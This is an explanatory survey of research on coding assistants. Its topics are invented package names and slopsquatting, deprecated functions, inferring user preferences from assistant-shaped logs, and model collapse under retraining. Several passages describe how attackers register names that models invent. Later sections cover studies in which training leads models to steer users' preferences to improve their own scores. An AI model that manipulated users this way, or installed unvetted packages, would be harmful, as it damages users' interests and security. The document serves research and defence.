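Python and JavaScript programmers usually install packages from two public registries, PyPI and npm, where anyone can upload a package. Language models sometimes name packages that neither registry contains. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, used 16 models to generate 576,000 code samples and checked whether every package the models listed for them existed. Commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages on average, and open-source models 21.7%. Together they invented 205,474 different names.

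The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package name and ran each one ten more times. The same name appeared in all ten answers for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Lowering the randomness of the model's output would not remove these repeated names, because the model assigns them a high probability. However, 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models.

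Few of the invented Python names were simple misspellings, since only 13.4% were within two characters of a real Python package. Another 8.7% were real JavaScript packages that the models had recommended for Python. Only 0.17% were packages that PyPI had deleted, so the models were mostly not repeating obsolete names from old code.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The rates of invented packages ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. The best commercial model in the earlier study, GPT-4 Turbo, also had a rate of 3.6%, so the leading models had barely improved. Open-weight models had improved much more, with DeepSeek V3.2 at 4.8%, in the middle of the commercial group.

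The two studies are only loosely comparable because Spracklen and colleagues asked each model which packages its code needed, while Churilov took names from install commands and import statements. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so newer models may have trained on them, which would tend to lower their rates of invented packages. Refusals make the newer models harder to compare with each other, since GPT-5.4-mini gave no usable code for nearly a third of the prompts.

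The five newer models had 104 invented package names in common. These were fewer than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names, but by Churilov's counts they made up about 42% of all uses of invented names (2,699 of 6,363).

This overlap doesn't show that the models learned the names from one another. Churilov suggests that some of the names come from tutorials that refer to a package informally. Python programmers install an imaging library called Pillow, for example, but write `import PIL` to use it, so a model can easily give PIL as the package name, a mistake people also make. Differences between install names and import names also caused errors in the researchers' tools, and Churilov removed 26 names from an earlier list because they came only from correct import statements.

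### Why recurring names create a security risk

Installing a package can run code on the user's computer. An attacker can therefore upload a malicious package under a name that models tend to invent and wait for someone to install it on a model's advice. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. The attack depends largely on models repeating the same invented names. If a thousand people ask the same question and get the same wrong name, a single upload can reach all of them. It can reach even more people if models from several companies invent that name.

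In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes how the researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models repeatedly told people to install `huggingface-cli`, a package that did not exist. Lanyado uploaded a harmless package under that name and counted 30,000 downloads in three months. Probably fewer than 30,000 people installed it because, as Cipollone and colleagues point out, download counts also include automated builds and copies made by mirror sites.

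Spracklen and colleagues add that other projects came to depend on Lanyado's package, so the invented name entered code that later models might train on. The package was also now real, so a program checking whether `huggingface-cli` existed would find it. This resembles the self-fulfilling predictions in the theory of performative prediction, because the models' false references to the package led Lanyado to create it.

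Attackers seem to rarely exploit invented package names. About six months after the five newer models produced their code, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or 1.1%. Churilov did not inspect most of the new packages, but at least one contained malware. Others may be legitimate projects or defenders' attempts to reserve the names.

Churilov accidentally posted online the list of invented package names common to all five models, which allowed a test of whether publishing such names encourages attackers. One of these 104 names was registered, compared with 24 of the 2,178 names that had stayed private. Both rates are about 1%, but the groups were so small that only a large effect would have shown up.

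The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had belonged to malware before the registries removed it. They may have learned some of these names from pages written while the packages were available. Attackers may also have picked plausible-sounding names that the models came up with independently.

### What removes the errors

Spracklen and colleagues tried three remedies on two small open models. The first gave the model a few real packages that might suit the task, found by searching a database. The second asked the model whether the packages it had named were real and had it try again if it answered no. The third fine-tuned the model on about 560,000 earlier responses, with every invented name removed. The table shows the share of packages that each model invented.

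| Remedy | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Suggest real packages | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Ask the model to check itself | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Fine-tune on filtered responses | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

The fine-tuning was in effect one round of retraining on filtered model output. It removed most of the targeted error, but the share of programming problems solved on a standard test fell from 51.4% to 25.3% for DeepSeek Coder and from 19.6% to 16.4% for CodeLlama. The examples paired code and questions with lists of packages, which may have taught DeepSeek Coder to list packages at the expense of writing programs. Filtering for one kind of error does not ensure the quality of whatever else a model learns.

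Checking names against the registry is simpler. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes doing this while the model is still writing, so that the model cannot finish an invented name. But an invented name will pass the check if an attacker has already registered it. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested models that run on a programmer's own computer and found that half of the names their detector flagged already existed on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. The detector flagged these only because it also used a classifier that examined each package's name and registry details.

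A package registry can introduce errors into training in the same way. Churilov describes a method by Spracklen and colleagues that retrains a model to avoid invented packages, using the registry to decide which names are valid. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, the method treats it as valid. The 1.1% registration rate suggests that invented names would seldom be registered by chance, but an attacker could deliberately register a few common ones.

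Documentation helps models avoid outdated calls, but they don't always follow it. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 270 changes that library maintainers had made after the models' training data ended. With only a short description of each change, the models at least partly adopted it in about 75% of their programs, and about 43% of the programs that adopted it ran. Multiplying the two averages suggests that roughly a third of all the programs both adopted the change and ran. With full documentation, 66% of the programs that adopted the change ran. Asking the models to reason first or check their work raised the share that ran by another 11 percentage points.

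Most of these were older or smaller models, including CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, so current models may do better. Cipollone and colleagues tested recent models and found that describing the needed function improved the models' choice of call by 10 to 20 points. Some of that gain probably came from clarifying what the programmer wanted. Telling the models which version of the library the project used made no measurable difference, although a programmer might naturally try this.

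An editor can also correct a suggestion. Wang and colleagues replaced each deprecated function with its successor while the model was writing, then let the model finish the line. This fixed more than 85% of the deprecated calls in every open model they tested. The method requires someone to maintain a list of replacements, and it would be wrong for a project that still uses the old version of the library.

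Coding agents can install packages, run tests and read the error messages. An agent that tries to install a package nobody has registered will get an error immediately, which should make invented packages much rarer in finished code. Tests would also catch many calls to removed functions. But an agent could install an attacker's package without any error, and ordinary tests seldom reveal an insecure line. Cipollone and colleagues add that a model looks up documentation only when it detects a gap in its knowledge, and nothing prompts it to look up a familiar function that still works.

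Nobody has yet measured most of these effects. Neither Churilov nor Cipollone and colleagues studied agents. Twist and Zhang did, but left invented names and deprecated functions to future work. The agents they studied rarely added new dependencies, and usually specified versions properly when they did. Errors that running the code would reveal can also go unnoticed if nobody runs it. Liu and colleagues found a Copilot commit that used an undefined constant, which stops the program when it reaches that line. The mistake remained in the project for more than three weeks.

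### The cost to new libraries

In Spracklen and colleagues' tests, the models that invented the fewest packages also recommended the fewest different packages, usually the best known. Prompts about recent topics produced invented names about 10% more often than prompts about older topics. A company could therefore reduce errors by training its model to stick to established libraries, but this would strengthen models' existing preference for pandas over Polars.

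Cipollone and colleagues saw a similar tendency within libraries. When models hadn't learned the right function for a particular version, they tended to use common functions that work in most versions. The resulting code often runs, but as with pandas and Polars, the next model's training data may contain fewer examples of the newer option. Whether this slows the spread of new functions in practice is unknown.

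New libraries also need people to build and maintain them. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) argues that assistants weaken the rewards for this work. Many maintainers earn money or reputation when users read their documentation, report problems or ask questions, and an agent can use a library without the user doing any of these things. In the paper's economic model, if maintainers have no other reward, wider use of AI agents reduces both the number of shared projects and their average quality, even though the agents make programming cheaper.

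The paper cites Tailwind CSS, a popular tool for designing web pages. Its downloads have kept rising, but its creator reported that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%. These declines are the creator's own account of one project. The paper's economic model does not address whether agents favour established libraries, because its users choose packages by quality and personal fit. It describes a separate way in which assistants could reduce the number of alternatives in future models' training data.

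A decline in public discussion could also weaken one of the main sources of corrections. Koren and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask and answer questions, by about 25% within six months. Answers there often explain why an old function no longer works and what to use now. With fewer such answers, a later model would depend more on official documentation and on code that may still contain the old function.

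### Following one error around the loop

No study described here has followed an error from a model's suggestion into a repository and then into a later model. Researchers have measured parts of this path separately, often with different models and errors. The table shows how far the evidence goes for each.

| Step | Deprecated functions | Insecure code | Invented packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models suggest it | Measured | Measured | Measured |
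| It enters public code | Counted, but without knowing who wrote it | Measured for commits credited to assistants | One documented case |
| It stays there | People update few outdated calls | Measured only together with other issues | Not measured |
| A later model learns it from there | Inferred | Not measured | Not measured |

Wang and colleagues reason that models learn deprecated functions from public repositories, because both old and new functions are common there. That is very likely true, but people wrote most of the old calls before assistants existed, so a model may suggest `torch.lstsq` without any influence from an earlier model's output.

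Invented package names would be easier to trace than old APIs or insecure code, provided no person had published them before a model suggested them. Researchers could search dated copies of public code for the first appearance of such a name after the model began suggesting it. They could then test whether a model trained on that code suggests the name more often than its predecessor did.

A rise alone would not show that published code was responsible, because a new model might invent the same name independently, as the 104 shared names suggest. Researchers would need to compare names that had got into public files with names that had not, matching them by how often the earlier models had suggested them. If only the published names became more common in the later model, the published code would be the likely cause. The test would work best with a model whose training data are open, since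 researchers could check that the data included those files.

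## Telling users' own preferences from habits the assistant taught

No record shows which library a programmer would have chosen without an assistant, so a company that trains on accepted suggestions has to infer it. Operators of recommender systems have worked on this problem longer than makers of assistants have, and most of the methods and measurements below come from them.

### Four reasons for the same acceptance

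A programmer who accepts a suggested pandas import may have wanted pandas anyway, may have preferred Polars but accepted pandas to save typing, or may be following a habit that earlier suggestions taught her. She may also have no strong habit and not have thought of Polars, which she would happily have accepted if the editor had suggested it.

The acceptance log looks the same in all four cases. If 600 of 1,000 programmers accept the import, anywhere from none to all 600 may have been about to type it anyway. A bigger log would not help, because it would not record what the same programmers would have done if the screen had shown something else.

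*Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (2026), which describes a system at the music-streaming company Spotify, puts this in terms of two outcomes. Y(1) is whether a user streams something after seeing a recommendation for it, and Y(0) is whether the same user streams it without one. The effect of the recommendation on users and content with features x is

τ(x) = P(Y(1) = 1 | x) − P(Y(0) = 1 | x)

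Only one of the two outcomes happens for a given user at a given moment. When τ is close to zero, the user is a "sure thing" who will stream the track either way.

Changing what the editor shows would separate some of the four reasons. The table gives the likely behaviour of a programmer in each case.

| Why she accepted pandas | If the editor suggested nothing | If it suggested Polars |
|---|---|---|
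| She wanted it | Types pandas | Dismisses Polars, types pandas |
| It saved effort | Types Polars | Accepts Polars |
| Earlier suggestions made it a habit | Types pandas | Dismisses Polars, types pandas |
| No alternative came to mind | Types pandas | Accepts Polars |

Withholding the suggestion shows which programmers were saving effort, and suggesting Polars also shows which ones hadn't thought of it. But a programmer behaves the same way in both tests whether she already had the preference or learned the habit from the assistant. To tell which, researchers need to know how she worked before she used the assistant, or how similar people who have never used it work.

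### Withholding suggestions at random

Spotify's system withholds a small, random fraction of eligible recommendations. Users who get a recommendation and users who don't are therefore alike on average, so the difference in their streaming estimates the average effect of recommending.

An assistant's influence could be measured by withholding its suggestions from some programmers. Suppose 70% of new table-loading files use pandas when the editor suggests it, and 52% when the editor suggests nothing. The suggestion then adds 18 percentage points. If 60% of the programmers who saw the suggestion accepted it, and it led nobody to avoid pandas, then three in ten acceptances changed the choice of library (18/60). The other seven in ten came from programmers who would have used pandas anyway.

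The assumption that the suggestion put nobody off matters because the same 18 points could come from 25% of programmers switching to pandas and 7% switching away. *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023), a survey, points out that randomized experiments cannot explain causes for individuals. A company could estimate τ for groups of similar files, but it could not tell whether the suggestion caused a particular acceptance.

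*Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) used natural experiments, in which outside events vary what people see much as an experimenter would, to study recommendations on product pages. It estimated that recommendations caused only about a quarter of the traffic that came through them, or roughly 8% of all traffic. The researchers treat this as an upper bound because they examined one product at a time, and shoppers on a site without recommendations would probably still find the products they already knew about. Crediting the recommender with every click on a recommendation would therefore overstate its effect at least fourfold. None of the work on assistants described so far gives an equivalent figure.

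Withholding single suggestions also misses learned habits, because a programmer who learned to use pandas from the assistant would type it anyway and count as a sure thing. To measure these habits, a company would have to keep the assistant from a random group of new users for months. If only 40% of that group's files used pandas, then 12 of the 52 points would be habit, and the assistant's full effect would be 30 points instead of 18. The test would be expensive and would fail if people in the group installed a competitor's assistant.

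Switching the assistant off for a few weeks at a time would be easier. If the pandas share among experienced users fell from 52% towards 40% during the break, continued suggestions must have been sustaining the habit. If it stayed at 52%, the test could not distinguish a lasting habit from an original preference.

A programmer's repositories from before she adopted an assistant are easy to examine, but her job and the available libraries have changed since then. It is better to compare the change in her work with the change over the same period among programmers who did not adopt an assistant. People who adopt one may still differ from people who don't, unless the company randomly decided who got access first.

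### Offering alternatives at random

To find out whether people would have liked something else, a company has to show it to them. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment of this kind at Netflix, with eight groups of about one million users each. Each group saw more titles of one sort, such as films or unscripted shows, in place of randomly chosen titles of other sorts. The researchers used the results to check their model's estimates of what viewers watch instead when a title becomes less prominent. The experiment changed recommendations about as much as Netflix's routine tests do, so it probably did viewers little harm.

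A coding assistant could suggest Polars to a small random share of programmers who are starting a file that loads a table. This would produce data on whether programmers accept Polars, which might otherwise be missing because the logs only cover libraries the assistant suggested. It would also show how many people who accept pandas would accept Polars just as readily.

Cursor measures how long users keep an edit, but this can't replace such a test. A programmer who accepted pandas to save effort has even more reason to keep it once fifty lines of code depend on it.

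### Correcting logs that a model has shaped

Most companies have far more ordinary logs than experimental data. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated what happens when a platform trains on such logs as if they reflected only users' tastes. They call this problem algorithmic confounding.

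The simulation had 100 users, whose tastes never changed, and six recommendation systems. One recommended items at random, and another was an ideal system that ranked items by how much each user would enjoy them. In each round, every user chose one item, guided by their own tastes and by how high the system had ranked it. When the researchers trained the systems only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, but the difference then disappeared. When the systems retrained in each of 90 rounds, all but the random one made users' choices more alike than ideal recommendations would have, and the effect grew without a matching gain in enjoyment. Users who got less enjoyment from the platform had generally made choices that became more like those of the user most similar to them.

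Because users' tastes were fixed in the simulation, the convergence came entirely from recommendations steering choices that then entered the training data. Habits taught by an assistant would add to this convergence. The simulation is simplified, though. For example, its users already knew on average 98% of an item's value to them before choosing it.

Chaney and colleagues add that testing recommenders on logs from an earlier one favours those similar to it. An assistant that offered Polars more often would look inaccurate when tested on logs collected while an older assistant was offering pandas. The researchers advise platforms to record what the system recommended alongside what users chose. In a preliminary test, weighting the data to correct for earlier recommendations reduced the excess convergence and increased users' enjoyment.

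The standard weighting method, inverse propensity scoring, gives more weight to choices that people had little opportunity to make. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) developed a version for search engines, where people click the top results partly because those are the ones they look at. *To Model or to Intervene* (2019) explains that if a user looks at a result with probability p (the propensity) and, having looked, clicks it with probability r, the chance of a click is p × r. Dividing each click by p recovers r.

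Suppose an assistant randomly suggests pandas in 9,000 of 10,000 new files and Polars in the other 1,000. Programmers accept pandas 3,600 times and Polars 500 times, so pandas has about seven times as many acceptances. Dividing each count by the probability that the assistant suggested that library gives 3,600/0.9 = 4,000 for pandas and 500/0.1 = 5,000 for Polars. Polars would therefore have received more acceptances than pandas if the assistant had suggested each library in all 10,000 files.

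The correction becomes unreliable when the model rarely shows an option. If the assistant had suggested Polars in only 100 files, each acceptance would count 100 times, so five more or fewer acceptances by chance would move the estimate by 500. If it had never suggested Polars, there would be no acceptances to weight. Cursor's Tab model already chooses partly at random, so the company could record the probability of each suggestion and weight its logs accordingly.

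Dismissals can also be misleading evidence of what users prefer. *Non-Clicks Mean Irrelevant?* (2020) points out that weighting the clicks still leaves a search engine biased against relevant results that nobody clicked, because training compares clicked results with unclicked ones. Similarly, if a programmer types past ghost text without reading it, the log will record a dismissal.

Even a perfect correction would show only what people would accept if the assistant offered it. In the example, the 50% who accept Polars still include people who accept it to save effort and people who have learned to like it.

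### Estimating influence from three successive models

Hardt shows how to estimate the feedback strength β from the scores of three successive models, without an experiment. In his simplest case, which has no regularization, each retrained model's score is a fixed part s that doesn't depend on the model, plus β times the previous model's score. Subtracting one round's score from the next cancels s, so β is the ratio of each change in score to the one before it.

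Suppose three models in a row predict that 20%, 50% and 68% of a certain kind of new file will use pandas. Then

β = (0.68 − 0.50) / (0.50 − 0.20) = 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.6

s = 0.50 − 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.38

stable point = 0.38 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.95

Continued retraining would settle at 95%, and a developer could calculate this without waiting for it to happen.

Whether 0.38 is the share of programmers who want pandas depends on how the assistant influences them. If its suggestions only add pandas users, as prominent display adds viewers to a video, then 38% of programmers would choose pandas unaided. If the assistant instead decides 60% of cases, suggesting pandas in proportion to its score, the 38 points come entirely from the other 40% of cases, and programmers choosing for themselves would pick pandas 95% of the time (0.38/0.4). The method recovers only the product of the stable signal and its strength,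 and the three scores are not enough to separate the two.

The calculation also assumes that only the model changes between rounds. Suppose pandas' true share rose from 20% to 50% to 68% for reasons unrelated to the assistant. The models would produce the same three scores, and the formula would still return β = 0.6, although the assistant had no influence. Hardt shows that once the stable part or the feedback strength drifts, the ratio of changes no longer isolates β. Gradual habit learning is one such drift, because the same suggestions have more influence on programmers who have seen them for a year.

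Small errors in the scores also matter. If the second score were 0.52, the formula would give β = 0.5 and a stable point of 0.84. If it were 0.48, the stable point would be 1.18, which is impossible for a share. The method also works only while the scores are changing, so it can't be used on a loop that has already settled.

Testing a fourth model would partly check the formula, which predicts a score of 0.38 + 0.6 × 0.68, or about 0.79. A very different score would show that an assumption had failed, but outside trends could still produce a matching one. Randomly varying the suggestions would avoid that problem.

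### What edits add

An edit carries more information than a keypress because it shows what the user wanted to change. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) compares training methods that imitate the edited text, treat it as preferred to the model's draft, or use the size of the edit as a penalty. It finds that no single method is always best, but a simple combination worked best in its two test domains.

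All three treat text that the user left alone as acceptable, which may be wrong if the draft influenced the user. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) gives an example with a simulated user that prefers writing aimed at young children. When asked to edit a summary of an article about hot dogs, the user made the style suitable for young children but kept the draft's question-and-answer format, which was not part of its preference. This is only one example, but it shows why samples written without a draft are useful for comparison. Similarly, a programmer who renames one variable in a suggested pandas program does not necessarily prefer pandas.

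Edits can also reflect facts the model can't access. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied clinicians' corrections to notes that an AI product had drafted for 30,000 patient encounters. They estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained added information that the model's inputs did not support. A clinician might add something the patient said after the recording stopped. Training on that edit teaches a model to add plausible details without evidence.

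Clinicians' real edits are not public, so Jeong and colleagues simulated them. Three small models drafted hospital summaries, and GPT-5.5 revised the drafts to match summaries that clinicians had written. After fine-tuning on these edits, one of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B, matched more of the medical terms in the clinicians' summaries (0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.25), but its score for factual accuracy fell from 3.4 to 1.9 out of 5. Reversing the unsupported edits before training kept much of the gain with little or no loss of accuracy.

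The researchers also tried to separate edits that would improve notes generally from edits that reflected one clinician's taste. GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on only 13 of 25 edits, and the experts were unanimous on only 16. If specialists often disagree about which edits are personal, a company will struggle to sort millions automatically. The simulation also leaves out how the draft influences the editor, because GPT-5.5 worked towards text that a clinician had written independently. Real clinicians may leave in phrases they would never have written, and the filter would keep those.

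### When changing users improves the score

A model can lower its error by changing the people it predicts, and this steering can arise without anyone intending it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when training leads to steering. In their simplest test, a model predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other stops varying in the next round, which makes later predictions easier.

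Ordinary training almost always led to the intended answer. The researchers then used population-based training, which trains many copies of a model at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, models often learned to give up a little accuracy now to make later rounds easier. The measure of success was the same, but the selection step rewarded copies that had changed their own environment.

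On a simulated news site, recommending a topic increased readers' interest in it, and uninterested readers gradually left. Population-based training made predictions more accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. In most runs, only one type of reader remained.

A company that tests several versions of an assistant and keeps the one with the highest acceptance rate is also selecting among copies. If each test lasted long enough for a version to change its users' tastes, the winner might be the version that taught people to accept its suggestions. Krueger and colleagues tried moving each copy between environments so that it could not benefit from its own changes, which worked in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site. For an assistant, that would mean regularly reassigning users between versions.

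Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose estimating such changes before deployment. They train a model on past interactions to predict how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender, and compare this with how those preferences would develop under random recommendations. They then penalize the recommender for moving people far from that baseline. In simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 35% worse on their metric than one that considered only the next choice, which scored 40% worse than the penalized one. The baseline is cautious by design, so the penalty also applies to changes that users would welcome.

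Rewarding a model only for the user's next choice does not remove the problem. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but reduces the reader's trust later. Cursor's Tab model learns from rewards for individual suggestions, so its training gives it little incentive to change a programmer's taste over time, but a suggestion she accepts easily today could still leave her with a worse habit.

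### Which preferences should count

Suppose all these methods worked, and a company knew that a programmer had preferred Polars, that its assistant had taught her pandas, and that she was now happy with pandas. It would still have to decide which preference to train on.

The 2024 paper gives the example of Bob, who at first does not want to see conspiracy theories. He rates the first one a system shows him −100, but it changes his preferences, and he rates each later one +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will show him conspiracy theories if it expects more than two rounds, since −100 + 100 + 100 is positive. Most people would call that manipulation, but the same numbers could describe a programmer who at first resents writing tests for her code and later values them. The paper concludes that the mathematical structure of such a case may not determine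 which outcome is right, so better measurement alone would not settle the question.

The paper compares eight answers and finds a weakness in each. The table gives six of them.

| Preferences that count | Argument for them | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Those the user started with | The system has no direct reason to change them | They lock in tastes the user might have outgrown |
| Those the user has at each moment | The user lives with the result at that moment | Changing tastes early can pay off later |
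| Those the user ends up with | People often judge better in hindsight | Any influence the user comes to endorse counts as success |
| Those the user would have developed without the system | Tastes can still change naturally | The system gets no credit for improving on that |
| One set chosen as correct, such as the user's considered views | A good choice leads to good results | Somebody has to make the choice |
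| All of them, each of which must rate the system at least as good as its absence | Nobody has to choose between them | Sometimes only doing nothing qualifies |

The other two answers restrict the system to short-term goals or forbid it to influence preferences at all. Assistants' training signals already favour some of these answers. Accepting a suggestion records what the user wants at that moment, while Cursor's measure of how long edits survive gives weight to the user's later judgement. Neither signal represents what the user wanted before having the assistant.

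Carroll and colleagues measure influence by comparing people's preferences with those they would have developed without the system. They do not treat influence as harmful in itself. An educational assistant is meant to teach. A programmer who used to paste user input straight into database commands may learn from an assistant to keep the two separate, which protects against a common attack. If she always wanted her program to be secure, the habit satisfies both her old and new preferences, so it passes the strictest test in the table. Replacing Polars with pandas fails that test if, by her original preferences, the result is worse than having no assistant.

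The same test would stop an assistant from teaching a reluctant programmer to write tests, even if she would later be grateful. A company could get closer to programmers' considered preferences by having them finish similar tasks with each library, without suggestions, and then choose. Their answers would still reflect past exposure, but they would have tried the alternative. This method is too slow for millions of small choices, so a company would have to save it for the few that shape a lot of later code, such as the choice of a default library.

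## Keeping retraining tied to human-origin data

A company can limit how far its models drift by including human-origin data in every round of retraining. This is text or code that, as far as anyone can establish, people wrote without an assistant. The company doesn't need to work out which preferences its users had before the assistant arrived. Researchers disagree about how much human-origin data a model needs, a debate that grew out of experiments on model collapse.

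### Training on nothing but model output

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into 64-token passages and had the model continue each one for another 64 tokens. They then trained the next model on these continuations, which made a dataset as large as the original. They repeated this for nine generations and ran the whole chain five times.

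"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" describes an experiment in which each generation of a language model was fine-tuned on text produced by the previous one. Fine-tuning on real text lowered perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text worse, from 115 to 34 on the original test articles. Training on model output left it 20 to 28 points higher. Given a passage about the building of church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. When each generation also received a random tenth of the original data, the later models were only slightly worse than the first, though this chain also trained for twice as many passes over the data.

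The experimental design was harsher than ordinary retraining because each dataset replaced the one before it and the models generated text with beam search, the less stable method in Taori and Hashimoto's experiments. Beam search tends to produce repetitive text, but penalizing repetition made the later models even worse.

Shumailov and colleagues also show that, even if every model copies the shares in its data perfectly, random losses eventually leave only one option. Each option's chance of being the one left equals its original share. If pandas started with two thirds of the files, it would be the one left two times in three.

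This process is slow when the sample is large. The chance that two randomly chosen files use different libraries is multiplied by 1 − 1/M each generation, where M is the number of files each generation sees. Over ten generations, it falls by about 3% with 300 files and 0.001% with a million. A large corpus would therefore lose its rarest libraries by chance long before the balance between the common ones shifted noticeably.

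### Replacing the data or adding to it

Developers rarely throw old data away. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and its third on 15 trillion. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. After each round, the latest model wrote a new collection of the same size. In one series of models, the new stories replaced the old ones as training data, and in the other they were added to all the earlier stories, including the originals.

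When new model-written data replaced the earlier training data, the models' error on the original kind of story kept rising. When the new data was added to the earlier data instead, error stayed level or fell for every model size and both temperatures tested. Accumulation also gives later models more data, so the researchers ran another chain in which purely model-written data replaced the old data but grew at the same rate as in accumulation. Those models still got worse, but more slowly.

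Accumulation worked less well for image generators trained on photographs of faces. Their error rose slowly, and the generated faces still varied in broad traits such as gender but lost details such as glasses. A model can lose rare features even when its average error stays within bounds.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the results with linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship between d inputs and an outcome. If the first model has error E, the error after n rounds is

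replacement: E × n

accumulation: E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

After ten rounds, the error is 10 times the first model's if new data replace the old, and 1.55 times if data accumulate. With accumulation, the ratio never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Each round adds random noise, but when data accumulate, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the training set. Its noise therefore moves the model only 1/i as far and adds only 1/i² as much to the squared error.

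*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that keeping all earlier data in the training pool can prevent collapse if the models meet certain mathematical conditions, but it also constructs models that collapse severely even when all the data are kept.

### How much model output is too much

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, studied retraining in which every round mixes the original data with output from the latest model. They proved that retraining stays near the best achievable model if the first model is good enough and the share of original data is large enough. In their experiments, image generators retrained on half real and half generated faces matched generators retrained on real faces alone, while retraining only on generated faces degraded the images. The proof covers only models that start close to the best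 one, so it doesn't show that retraining would repair a poor first model.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a bleaker conclusion. In their regression setting, a model trains on n examples, of which a fixed share p comes from a flawed source. Its error is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²

where σ² is the noise in the data and c² measures how far the flawed source departs from the real one. More data shrink the first term but not the second, so the error stops falling at p²c² unless the flawed share itself shrinks towards zero.

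Dohmatob and colleagues give 1% as an example of a share that causes this, while *Context Collapse* (2026) cites the result with 0.1%. The formula has no threshold, but the size of the floor matters in practice. If σ² and c² are both 1, the two terms are equal at 1/p² examples per input, which is 4 if half the data are flawed, 100 if a tenth are, and 10,000 if 1% are. A developer with less data than that would gain more from collecting more examples than from removing the flawed ones.

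The researchers also trained GPT-2 models on children's stories, varying the share written by a model. The model-written stories slowed the improvement that more data usually brings. The researchers expect the improvement to eventually plateau, as the theory predicts, but they did not show this.

The disagreement shrinks once the source of the model output is clear. In Dohmatob and colleagues' main result, the flawed source never improves. They also tried letting each new model write the next round's share, alongside real data. The mismatch then changes with each round:

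c²(next) = σ²d/n + p² × c²(now)

The error floor disappears because the source improves along with the models. The error settles at σ²d/n divided by 1 − p², where p is the model-written share of the data. When half the data are model-written, this is 1.33 times the ordinary error. But in experiments, this mixture did worse than training on the real half alone. The formula predicts the opposite because the real half has only half as many examples, so the simplified theory probably misses something.

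The table puts the regression results side by side.

| What each model trains on | What happens to its error |
|---|---|
| Only the latest model's output, the same amount each round | Grows in proportion to the number of rounds |
| Only the latest model's output, more of it each round | Grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds |
| The original data and everything models have written since | Levels off at no more than 1.64 times the first model's error |
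| A fixed share of real data and the rest from the latest model | Levels off near the error with real data only |
| A fixed share from a flawed source that never improves | Stops falling as the dataset grows |

Researchers define "collapse" differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean error that grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues mean error that stops falling with more data, so they could disagree about whether the same model has collapsed and both be right. Guo and colleagues mention a review that counted eight definitions. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) surveys the theory and concludes that collapse tends to occur when training lacks enough natural data, and that mixing in clean data helps for a broad range of methods.

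Public code combines cases from several rows of the table. Developers keep old code, which resembles accumulation, but a developer who favours recent files moves closer to replacement. Some public code comes from old assistants whose output will never improve, and it stays in repositories beside code from newer models.

### Fresh data in every round

Hardt applies his theory of stable signals to language models. Suppose each new training set contains a share λ of text from the latest model and a share 1 − λ of fresh human text. For a given context, let P* be the human distribution over the next token and P(t) the model's distribution at round t. Then

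P(t+1) − P* = λ × (P(t) − P*)

Each round of retraining leaves a fraction λ of the gap between the model and human writing, where λ is the synthetic share of the training data. With a synthetic share of 0.8, about 11% of the gap remains after ten rounds (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107). If programmers writing unaided chose Polars 40% of the time and the first model suggested it 20% of the time, the model would suggest it about 38% of the time after the tenth retraining.

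The gap still closes completely if the fresh share shrinks over time, provided the shares add up to infinity. This happens if the share is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If it is 1/4, then 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the original gap never closes.

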